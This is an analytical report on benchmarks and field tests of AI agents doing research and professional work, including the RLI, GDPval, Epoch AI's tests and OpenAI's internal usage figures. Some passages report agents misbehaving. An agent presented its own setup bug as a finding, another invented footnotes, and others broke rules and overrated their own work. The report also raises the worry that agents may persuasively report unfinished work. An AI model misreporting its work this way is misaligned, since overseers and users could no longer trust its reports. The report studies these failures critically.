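The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures. Sol did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, which was an improvement on the mostly artificial data in the first runs. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its time unused. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

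### How far two rejections can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Bad luck is a less likely explanation here because neither paper came close to acceptance and the same faults appeared in the pilot runs and in the repeat with Sol. Still, both questions are about machine learning, and agents might do better on research that needs less creativity.

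The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. But some of the faults don't depend on taste. For example, a few failed attempts don't prove that something is impossible, and the agents' own AI reviewers also objected to that conclusion.

The core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and one of them co-wrote the TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the reviews and much of the underlying record.

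The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem for any claim about doctorates. The original researchers took months and used far more computing power, and nobody gave a person with a Ph.D. the same question and six days. Many such people would probably have failed to produce a top conference paper in that time, and NeurIPS rejects most papers by human researchers, so the rejections don't show that the agents did worse than a person would have. The logs are better evidence on this point, because a capable researcher who knew that the paper was inadequate would be very unlikely to stop with most of the budget unused.

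### Papers accepted by peer review

In contrast to these rejections, two AI systems got papers past reviewers in 2025. The Japanese company Sakana submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed in advance. Intology, a start-up, reported that ACL, the main conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare that manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers.

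This nominally comes close to the peer-review standard for a doctorate, but acceptance at an AI conference is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. Kirgis and colleagues report, based on the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, that about half of the variation in scores was subjective and that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers often work outside their specialty, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line.

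AI-generated papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is about 80%. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but the one accepted paper was at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. Zochi's paper passed a more demanding review, but humans helped with it, so it is hard to say how much the system contributed.

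Even when a published paper is good work, readers can't judge how well the system does research unless they know how many papers it produced, how many the developer submitted and what people contributed to each. Neither system went through anything comparable to a thesis defence.

### Judging which research is worth doing

The shadow evaluations suggest that poor judgment causes much of the trouble, and several studies test judgment on its own. METR has added this kind of work to its tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a benchmark of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). In June, METR had watched Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices in an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

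METR's November update included two more tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Meeting that bar apparently does not require the tests to be useful to METR. The improvement over one year is still considerable, although Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

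Choosing between research proposals takes less work than designing a test and is easier to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs with a preferred proposal in each. The team estimated that a human researcher would agree with these preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

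With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%. Its judgment was probably worse than the researchers' and may have been little better than guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports that newer models did no better in a November rerun, with two scoring near chance and one below it. A score slightly below 50% means little on a test this small, but the models' rapid gains on exams and timed tasks haven't carried over to it.

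TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and researchers can be wrong about which ideas will work. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) describes two studies by Si and colleagues that illustrate the problem. In blind comparisons, experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

Kanke's own study runs every proposed experiment instead of relying on first impressions. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code but no suggestion about what to investigate. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments, set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance that the result would meet it, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Other agents then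 ran the experiments, and three language models judged them.

Of the 415 proposals, 194 (47%) led to experiments that were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these (18% of all proposals) also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About 44% of all proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written after seeing only the paper, and 5% opened a new direction. The agents often had the same idea. For example, one paper argued that its method was correct, and the four larger models all wrote down the same check of that argument first, both alone and as teams.

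The proposal an agent ranked first matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did so more often than the proposal the agent had written first. The agents' predictions of how the experiments would turn out were better than assuming the average success rate. They were not measurably better than predictions by a fresh copy of the same model that had seen the paper and the proposals but had not searched the literature or read the code.

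An experiment can miss its threshold and still support the idea it tests. Four of the agents and teams tested the same idea on one paper, and the judges thought all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at eight and missed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed their own thresholds in 25% of sound experiments, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, partly because Astra and Sol usually set stricter tests. They also proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

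Kanke's results depend heavily on language models' judgments of the work's value and novelty. Two of the three judges were also among the six models tested. Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one GPU, so the study covers only the earliest stage of research. The study had no comparison group of human researchers proposing experiments from the same papers, who might also have chosen many obvious follow-ups.

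### Evidence against a hypothesis

Good judgment also means changing one's mind when an experiment contradicts one's hypothesis. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on a study by the materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues, who observed agents doing common reasoning tasks in chemistry. A typical task was to identify the chemicals in an unknown solution. The agents could use tools to run experiments, some simulated and some with real equipment.

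The researchers labelled each step of 619 tasks. In 68% of the tasks, the agent ignored evidence at least once, and in 53% it made a claim without evidence. Agents successfully revised their output in response to contrary evidence only 26% of the time. Krishnan said that an agent would keep its hypothesis or plan even when clear evidence showed it was wrong.

An agent can reach the right answer this way, so a benchmark that scores only answers would miss the problem. The study is less informative about the best agents of late 2026 because, according to Science News, the team did not test *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. All the leading models now do this.

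The agents in the shadow evaluations were reasoning models, and they made almost the opposite mistake. They quickly abandoned hypotheses after small, inconclusive tests, but never changed the overall direction of a project despite repeated bad reviews. Research requires judging how much a result should count, and the agents in both studies did this poorly.

### Missing ability or a poor harness

Current models may lack some ability that open-ended research requires, or they may have it but work in harnesses or under instructions that prevent them from using it. If the harness is the cause, developers could close much of the gap in performance between scored and open-ended research without training a new model.

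Some of the failures Kirgis and colleagues found look like harness problems. A simple program can count pages or warn an agent that half its credits are unspent. OpenClaw's bug also forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each time the agent lost some of its accumulated context. That could explain some of the forgotten instructions, though the agent with 14 restarts showed the same failures as the agent with five. Before the experiment, two thirds of the collaborators the team surveyed said the harness might explain a failed run.

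In the repeat in Codex, the harness sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent no longer underspent, but it spent its money too early and had little left for a large experiment or for writing. A stricter harness could reserve part of the budget for each stage, but someone would still have to decide how to divide it, and a good researcher revises that division whenever the results change.

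Better instructions didn't help much with exploration. In pilot runs the agents committed to an approach too early, so the team set a 48-hour minimum before an agent could start writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still settled on an approach within hours. When the team gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of the failed pilots and asked it to improve the harness, it showed much the same fault it was supposed to correct, making sweeping changes based on single examples.

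Prime Intellect ran Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in two harnesses. It closed 52% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's own harness and 46% in the other, while different models ranged from about 8% to 82%. The choice of model mattered far more than the harness here, though this is a single comparison on a task with a fixed score. Kanke likewise found that teams of agents cost over 50% more than single agents, without clearly proposing better experiments.

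TASTE and METR's philosophical arguments provide more direct evidence that models lack ability. Choosing between two proposals requires no GPUs, budget or memory of work done days earlier. A different prompt might raise the scores a little, but a faulty harness can hardly explain why the best models do so poorly at a task that consists of reading and choosing. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar result from Epoch AI, in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times without improving, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

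The same kind of harness has also worked well for other tasks. In an earlier experiment by much of the same team, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw built an iPhone app and released it without help, so OpenClaw could evidently support a long project when the goal was clear.

The way agents are trained may explain why they lack this ability. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. One possible way around this is to train agents using an AI reviewer that can recognise good research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations consistently rejected the bad papers, but they never saw a good one, so they may reject everything.

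On balance, the evidence suggests that the weak experiments and the failure to change direction came mainly from a lack of ability. The harness probably contributed more to the wasted budgets and broken rules. Neither cause is necessarily permanent. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 produced papers so poor that the team did not send them to the authors, so more reasoning alone made a visible difference.

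The shadow evaluations cannot cleanly separate the effects of the model and the harness, because the repeat changed both. A better test would give the same questions to several models in one harness, then to one model in several harnesses. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 and to vary the harness. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than these.

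## Professional work compared with human workers

A client who orders a floor plan needs it to be accurate, complete, and about as good as what another architect would deliver for the same money, but it doesn't have to be original. Several benchmarks test agents on this kind of work and compare the results with professionals' work. These professionals qualify through job experience and don't need a doctorate, so the comparisons are mainly evidence about whether agents can replace workers.

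Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results can both be right because the two tests differ in what an agent has to deliver and in what counts as failure.

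### Blind comparison with an expert's work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly 200 projects from industry experts in the occupations that add most to US GDP. Each project would take a person hours or days. Other experts compare the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. An agent reaches parity when these graders rate its work as highly overall as the professional's.

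GPT-5.2 had done this by February 2026, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet AI's economic effects remained muted, and Epoch AI concluded that GDPval was not working well as an early sign of automation. It attributed this to the gap between clean benchmark tasks and messier real jobs.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's leading models, because agents barely existed when OpenAI designed the tasks. They were launching a rival benchmark, but their point about age is fair. Once models match the experts, comparing the two can show little further progress. GDPval is still the general benchmark that AI companies most often include in major model announcements.

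A blind comparison also measures preference rather than usefulness. A grader may prefer an agent's report to the professional's even if both need corrections before anyone can send them out.

### Projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that people had already completed. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited experienced freelancers on Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought samples of their past projects. The team found other projects elsewhere online. The final set has 240 projects, including product design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633.

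The agent gets the client's brief and input files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard.

| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
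| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which ran at high effort. The 41.3% rate is 99 of the 240 projects, compared with six for Manus a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the increase.

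Better harnesses account for some of the improvement. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center found this review especially useful because the working agents were too optimistic about their own output, as were the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments.

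The early failures were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or empty files in 18%, with some deliverables counted in more than one category. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had ordered eight minutes. By July the faults were subtler. Asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a convincing picture of it but modelled the prongs that hold the stone too roughly for professional work.

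The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well they can recognise good work. When nearly every deliverable is bad, two people who each accepted 2.5% of them at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex. An agent that succeeds on 40% of projects gives evaluators many more borderline deliverables to judge.

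A rate of 41.3% also doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of remote work. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. It therefore decided against calculating time horizons, which assume that success rates fall as tasks get longer. For example, the agents still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

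### Workflows scored by a program

Human grading is slow and expensive, so Sun and colleagues used programs to grade Agents' Last Exam wherever they could. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had completed themselves, often over days or weeks. Only about a tenth of the tasks are public, to limit contamination.

An agent works on a remote computer with the software a professional would use, and a program compares the agent's output with the expert's. Most tasks have a *gate*, a condition that the output must meet before it can earn any points. For example, an agent that plans the path of a cutting tool scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however precise the rest of the path is. A few tasks, such as those involving video clips, need a language model as judge, and Sun and colleagues restrict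 it to narrow yes-or-no questions.

For each group of tasks, the paper reports the full-pass rate, which is the share of tasks with a perfect score, and the mean score, which includes partial credit.

| Agent | Near-Term: full passes / mean score | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% / 64.7% | 22.7% / 36.0% | 0% / 11.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% / 63.4% | 20.9% / 34.1% | 0% / 5.2% |
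| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 26.9% / 60.2% | 10.9% / 27.5% | 0% / 5.2% |

GPT-5.5 earned almost two thirds of the points on the easiest group of tasks, Near-Term, but fully completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. No agent in the study completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group, Last-Exam.

In September, OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra but did not specify the measure. The same table lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, whereas Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5 fully passed 22.0% of all tasks and earned about 40% of the points. Astra's score therefore probably includes partial credit, and its full-pass rate may be much lower.

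There is no human baseline in the usual sense, because no other professionals were given the same tasks with the agents' five-hour limit. An expert completed each task to produce its reference output, which proves that the task is possible, but some experts would surely fail strict automated checks too.

Sun and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong approach in about three quarters of its failures. They attribute this mainly to missing knowledge of the field. The agent often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used specialised software. This is surprising because such models do so well on expert-written exams, and it suggests that they are better at a field's theory than at its everyday practice.

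### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI took a more direct approach by trying to automate its own jobs. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from Ho's own work and expected to use the results if they were good enough, but none were. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a forecasting survey from data Ho supplied, but it left out some of the survey's questions and gave unsupported explanations. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would for a human writer. The revision fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided it would be easier to start again.

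In a larger test that followed in October, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

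The graders used a rubric of the requirements that Epoch AI would expect an employee's work to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

They also warn against concluding that agents can do 65% of the job, since the requirements that agents met may have been the easy ones. For example, agents suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful graduate student would probably have noticed that so many blank answers pointed to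 a fault in the setup.

Fable 5.1 failed at design for a different reason. It had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from, but put so much information into its own that readers would have had trouble finding the point. The human designer made a simple chart. Agents did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to infer a standard from examples or use judgment.

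Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's overall capabilities index. Epoch AI is a small research organisation with exacting editorial standards, and its staff designed the tasks, wrote the requirements and judged the results. Models might satisfy a company with more routine work much sooner.

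### Software, finance and making arrangements

In January 2025, Axios gave the examples of payment software, an investment decision and a staff retreat. By late 2026, there was at least some evidence on each kind of work.

Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark tests whether agents can build software from a specification. One of Ho's three tasks in February was of the same kind. An agent had to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty adjustable numbers. The agent had the scientific paper, the original website and a description of the graphs to work from.

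Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios. Ho guessed that someone who knew the paper would need several days for the task, and gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026. This kind of failure matters for payment software, because a site that runs smoothly but calculates the wrong amounts is worse than one that crashes.

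Agents have improved at practical programming since then. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on OpenAI's internal set of database migrations, a task in which engineers move records from one system to another. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 42.7%.

Scores in finance depend heavily on the test. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 earned roughly 50% to 55% of the points in business and law. On GDPx, which Kan and colleagues built with 14 companies that specialise in such tasks, nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law, and the best overall score was 12%. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in an update later in November.

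GDPx was designed to contain problems that the best models of autumn 2026 could seldom solve. Its zeros show that such problems exist, but not how common they are in a financial analyst's week, so they don't show that agents are useless to an analyst. *APEX-Agents* (2026) comes closer to ordinary practice. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, and agents work with the same data and software that a person would use. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, notes that a language model does the grading. The measures include pass^8, the chance that eight attempts at a task all succeed.

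Planning a retreat mostly means operating websites and office software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long desktop computer tasks that require carrying information between applications and taking earlier records into account. A program checks the final files and settings. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

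Those scores give partial credit and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. Booking a retreat involves live websites, changing prices and payments, which an offline test can't include. Partial credit also overstates success on this kind of work. An agent that books the flights and meeting rooms for the right week but the hotel for the wrong one gets two thirds of the bookings right, yet the group has nowhere to stay.

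Ho's third task in February was an ordinary chore of this kind, moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter platform and Epoch AI's website, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. Another copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

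Since then, agents have become more capable and less prone to harmful mistakes. In an internal OpenAI test of computer tasks chosen to provoke such mistakes, GPT-6 Astra made them in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

The most striking win over professionals is in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from Microsoft AI, describes a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

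The hard cases favour a system with very broad knowledge. Medical journals tend to publish unusual cases, and a generalist would normally call in a specialist for these, so the 36% figure doesn't show how well a hospital would do. This objection applies much less to the emergency cases, which are closer to what generalists see, and the system still led on those by 33 percentage points.

But a simulation leaves out much of a physician's work. Somebody has already examined the patient, decided which observations to record and established the correct diagnosis. In a real emergency department, the doctor has to notice that a patient looks worse than the test results suggest, or that the patient's account is inconsistent. Treatment often has to start before anyone is sure what is wrong. A test case needs a known answer, but some real patients have no serious illness and others leave without a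 firm diagnosis. The doctor is also looking after other patients, and is responsible if one of them comes to harm.

The format may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage, since they are used to examining patients in person and asking colleagues for advice. The study is strong evidence that an AI system can outperform generalist physicians in a simulation at choosing questions and tests and reasoning from the results. A hospital would need evidence from real patients, including their health outcomes, before replacing a doctor with such a system.

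### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Who grades | Recent result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | A self-contained task | Work as good as an expert's | Industry experts | Parity for GPT-5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Work a client would accept, at least as good as the freelancer's | Three human evaluators | 41.3% for Fable 5.2 |
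| Agents' Last Exam | A task description, files and software | A perfect score, or partial credit | Mostly programs | 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, probably with partial credit |
| Epoch AI's work test | A new employee's context | Every requirement met | The employer | None of six models succeeded |

Part of the difference comes from how much preparation was done for the agent. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional who did the job also supplied the brief and files, so the team could be confident that nothing necessary was missing. Epoch AI's agents had to work out what good work looked like from old examples and documents. Employees do this all the time and usually learn it within weeks if they can ask a colleague, but an agent with one attempt and nobody to ask has to get it right immediately.

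How the scoring treats flaws matters even more. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit it scores 90% on average, but it meets all ten in only 35% of projects. At 95% per requirement, its average score rises by only five points, but the share of flawless projects rises to 60%. An agent that meets each requirement 65% of the time would deliver a flawless project about once in 74 attempts.

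Real flaws aren't independent, and clients forgive small ones, but the same arithmetic helps explain how the automation rate could rise from 15.8% to 41.3% in a few months without a similar improvement in the models' underlying abilities. It also means that Epoch AI's score could stay at "none" for a long time and then change quickly.

One project from the Remote Labor Index shows how the same output can both pass and fail. The client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a home, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model of the room was a misshapen block with no surface detail.

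If the floor plan and the layouts had been fine, the agent would have scored 90% on a checklist of ten requirements, only one of which was that the picture match the model. A program that gave a zero to any project failing that requirement would have given the agent a zero. A grader who looked only at the pictures might have preferred the agent's to the architect's, but an evaluator who opened the 3D file would have rejected the project. So would a client who had ordered a bathtub based on the picture and found that it didn't fit.

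The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened the AI's deliverable and the human's and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for earlier models matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (43), while people accepted 6.25% (15), so at least 28 projects passed with the judge but failed with people. According to the Center, a judge has to operate professional software to find the faults in such work, and agents are still weak at this. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it can track progress even though its absolute scores are far too high.

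The choice of tasks can also determine the result in advance. Sun and colleagues reserved the Last-Exam group for the hardest workflows, on which most agents score zero, so the group's low scores partly reflect how it was chosen. On a smaller scale, Epoch AI removed making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, agents could keep failing the test while taking over more of the job.

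## Records of agents used inside AI companies

Epoch AI tried agents on a handful of its own tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers use them all day. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how much work its agents do and how often they need help. These accounts cover real work, but nobody gave the same tasks to people for comparison, and OpenAI, which sells agents, chose which figures to release.

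An AI company is also about the easiest place for an agent to be useful, because nearly all the work happens on computers and the staff know the agents' weaknesses better than most customers do. Agents probably do worse in most other workplaces.

### Agent-workdays and spending

The first account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, appeared on 6 September 2026. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle some jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days.

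By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, about what one agent would total by running all day and night. Subagents' hours also count, so an agent that runs for two hours alongside three subagents uses a full agent-workday.

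Fortune (2026) described this as "more than three days of research output" for every day that a human researcher works. But the figure measures running time, which can understate an agent's output if it finishes a three-hour job in 20 minutes, or overstate it if it spends a whole night repeating an experiment with a bug. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

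Use then grew very quickly. OpenAI published its second account, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The October figures in the table come from two press reports about that account, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
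| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* of researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day", but a tenth of them used more than that. The amounts are also a poor guide to how much work agents do. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice as much, the dollar amount doubles even if the work stays the same. OpenAI lists switching to more expensive models as one reason for the increase, along with changes in the models' behaviour and their harnesses.

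OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's classification. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a tiny share. Decisions take few words to write down, so their share of the text understates their importance. Still, according to OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

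Some of the better evidence that agents are useful is a drop in researchers' requests for human help. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

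### Success with and without help

In its November account, OpenAI estimated how often agents complete delegated research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rate at which OpenAI's agents finished work alone varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. This only partly matches what Epoch AI saw. Its agents did best on well-defined work such as coding, but OpenAI's agents usually couldn't finish inference code alone, though that is also coding.

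The other 75% of complex inference coding tasks includes some that an agent completed after a person stepped in, so Udinmwen's summary is wrong to count them all as failures. In its September account, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. If exactly half still did in October, agents would have completed about 70% of these tasks, half of them with help.

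An intervention might be a one-line clarification or a message that the agent's whole approach is wrong, and both count the same in the published figures. An agent that needs some guidance could still be doing doctoral-level work, since doctoral candidates have supervisors. But these tasks take a person a day at most, and few supervisors expect to step in during an ordinary day's work.

These success rates are far lower than would be expected from METR's time horizons. Fitting METR's type of curve to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the gap is because OpenAI's measure counts any intervention against the agent, even if the agent would have succeeded anyway. Researchers also give agents work that depends on a particular codebase and unstated expectations,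 whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. The same rough calculation gives about 50 minutes for March, so the horizon on OpenAI's real work doubled about every five months.

### How a model scores the sessions

OpenAI used an agent to classify the records of its researchers' sessions. This agent sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent doing each task had succeeded. Nobody timed a person doing these tasks or marked each result by hand.

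For the September graphs, OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 out of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. The published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the unclear sessions failed, to 70%, if they all succeeded. OpenAI also left out data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

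Sessions with unclear outcomes probably differ from the others. A researcher may close a session without comment because the agent's code was useless, which would make the published success rate too high, or because the code was satisfactory, which would make it too low.

The classifier can also be wrong about sessions that look clear. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human evaluators did. If OpenAI's classifier is too lenient by a constant amount, the measured level is too high but the increase since March is about right. If newer agents write more persuasive reports of work they haven't finished, the increase is also overstated.

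OpenAI called its September measurements preliminary and used an updated method in November. The March and October rates are comparable with each other, but not with the September graphs.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Older and newer models may therefore have been given different tasks, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same ones.

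Agents' overall success rate can rise without the agents improving, if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of those tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a quarter to half of the delegated tasks, and the rest are inference-code tasks, the overall rate rises from 38.5% to 52%. Monitoring did grow as a share of agents' work at OpenAI between January and August. Comparing tasks of similar length doesn't solve the problem, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task would still be grouped together.

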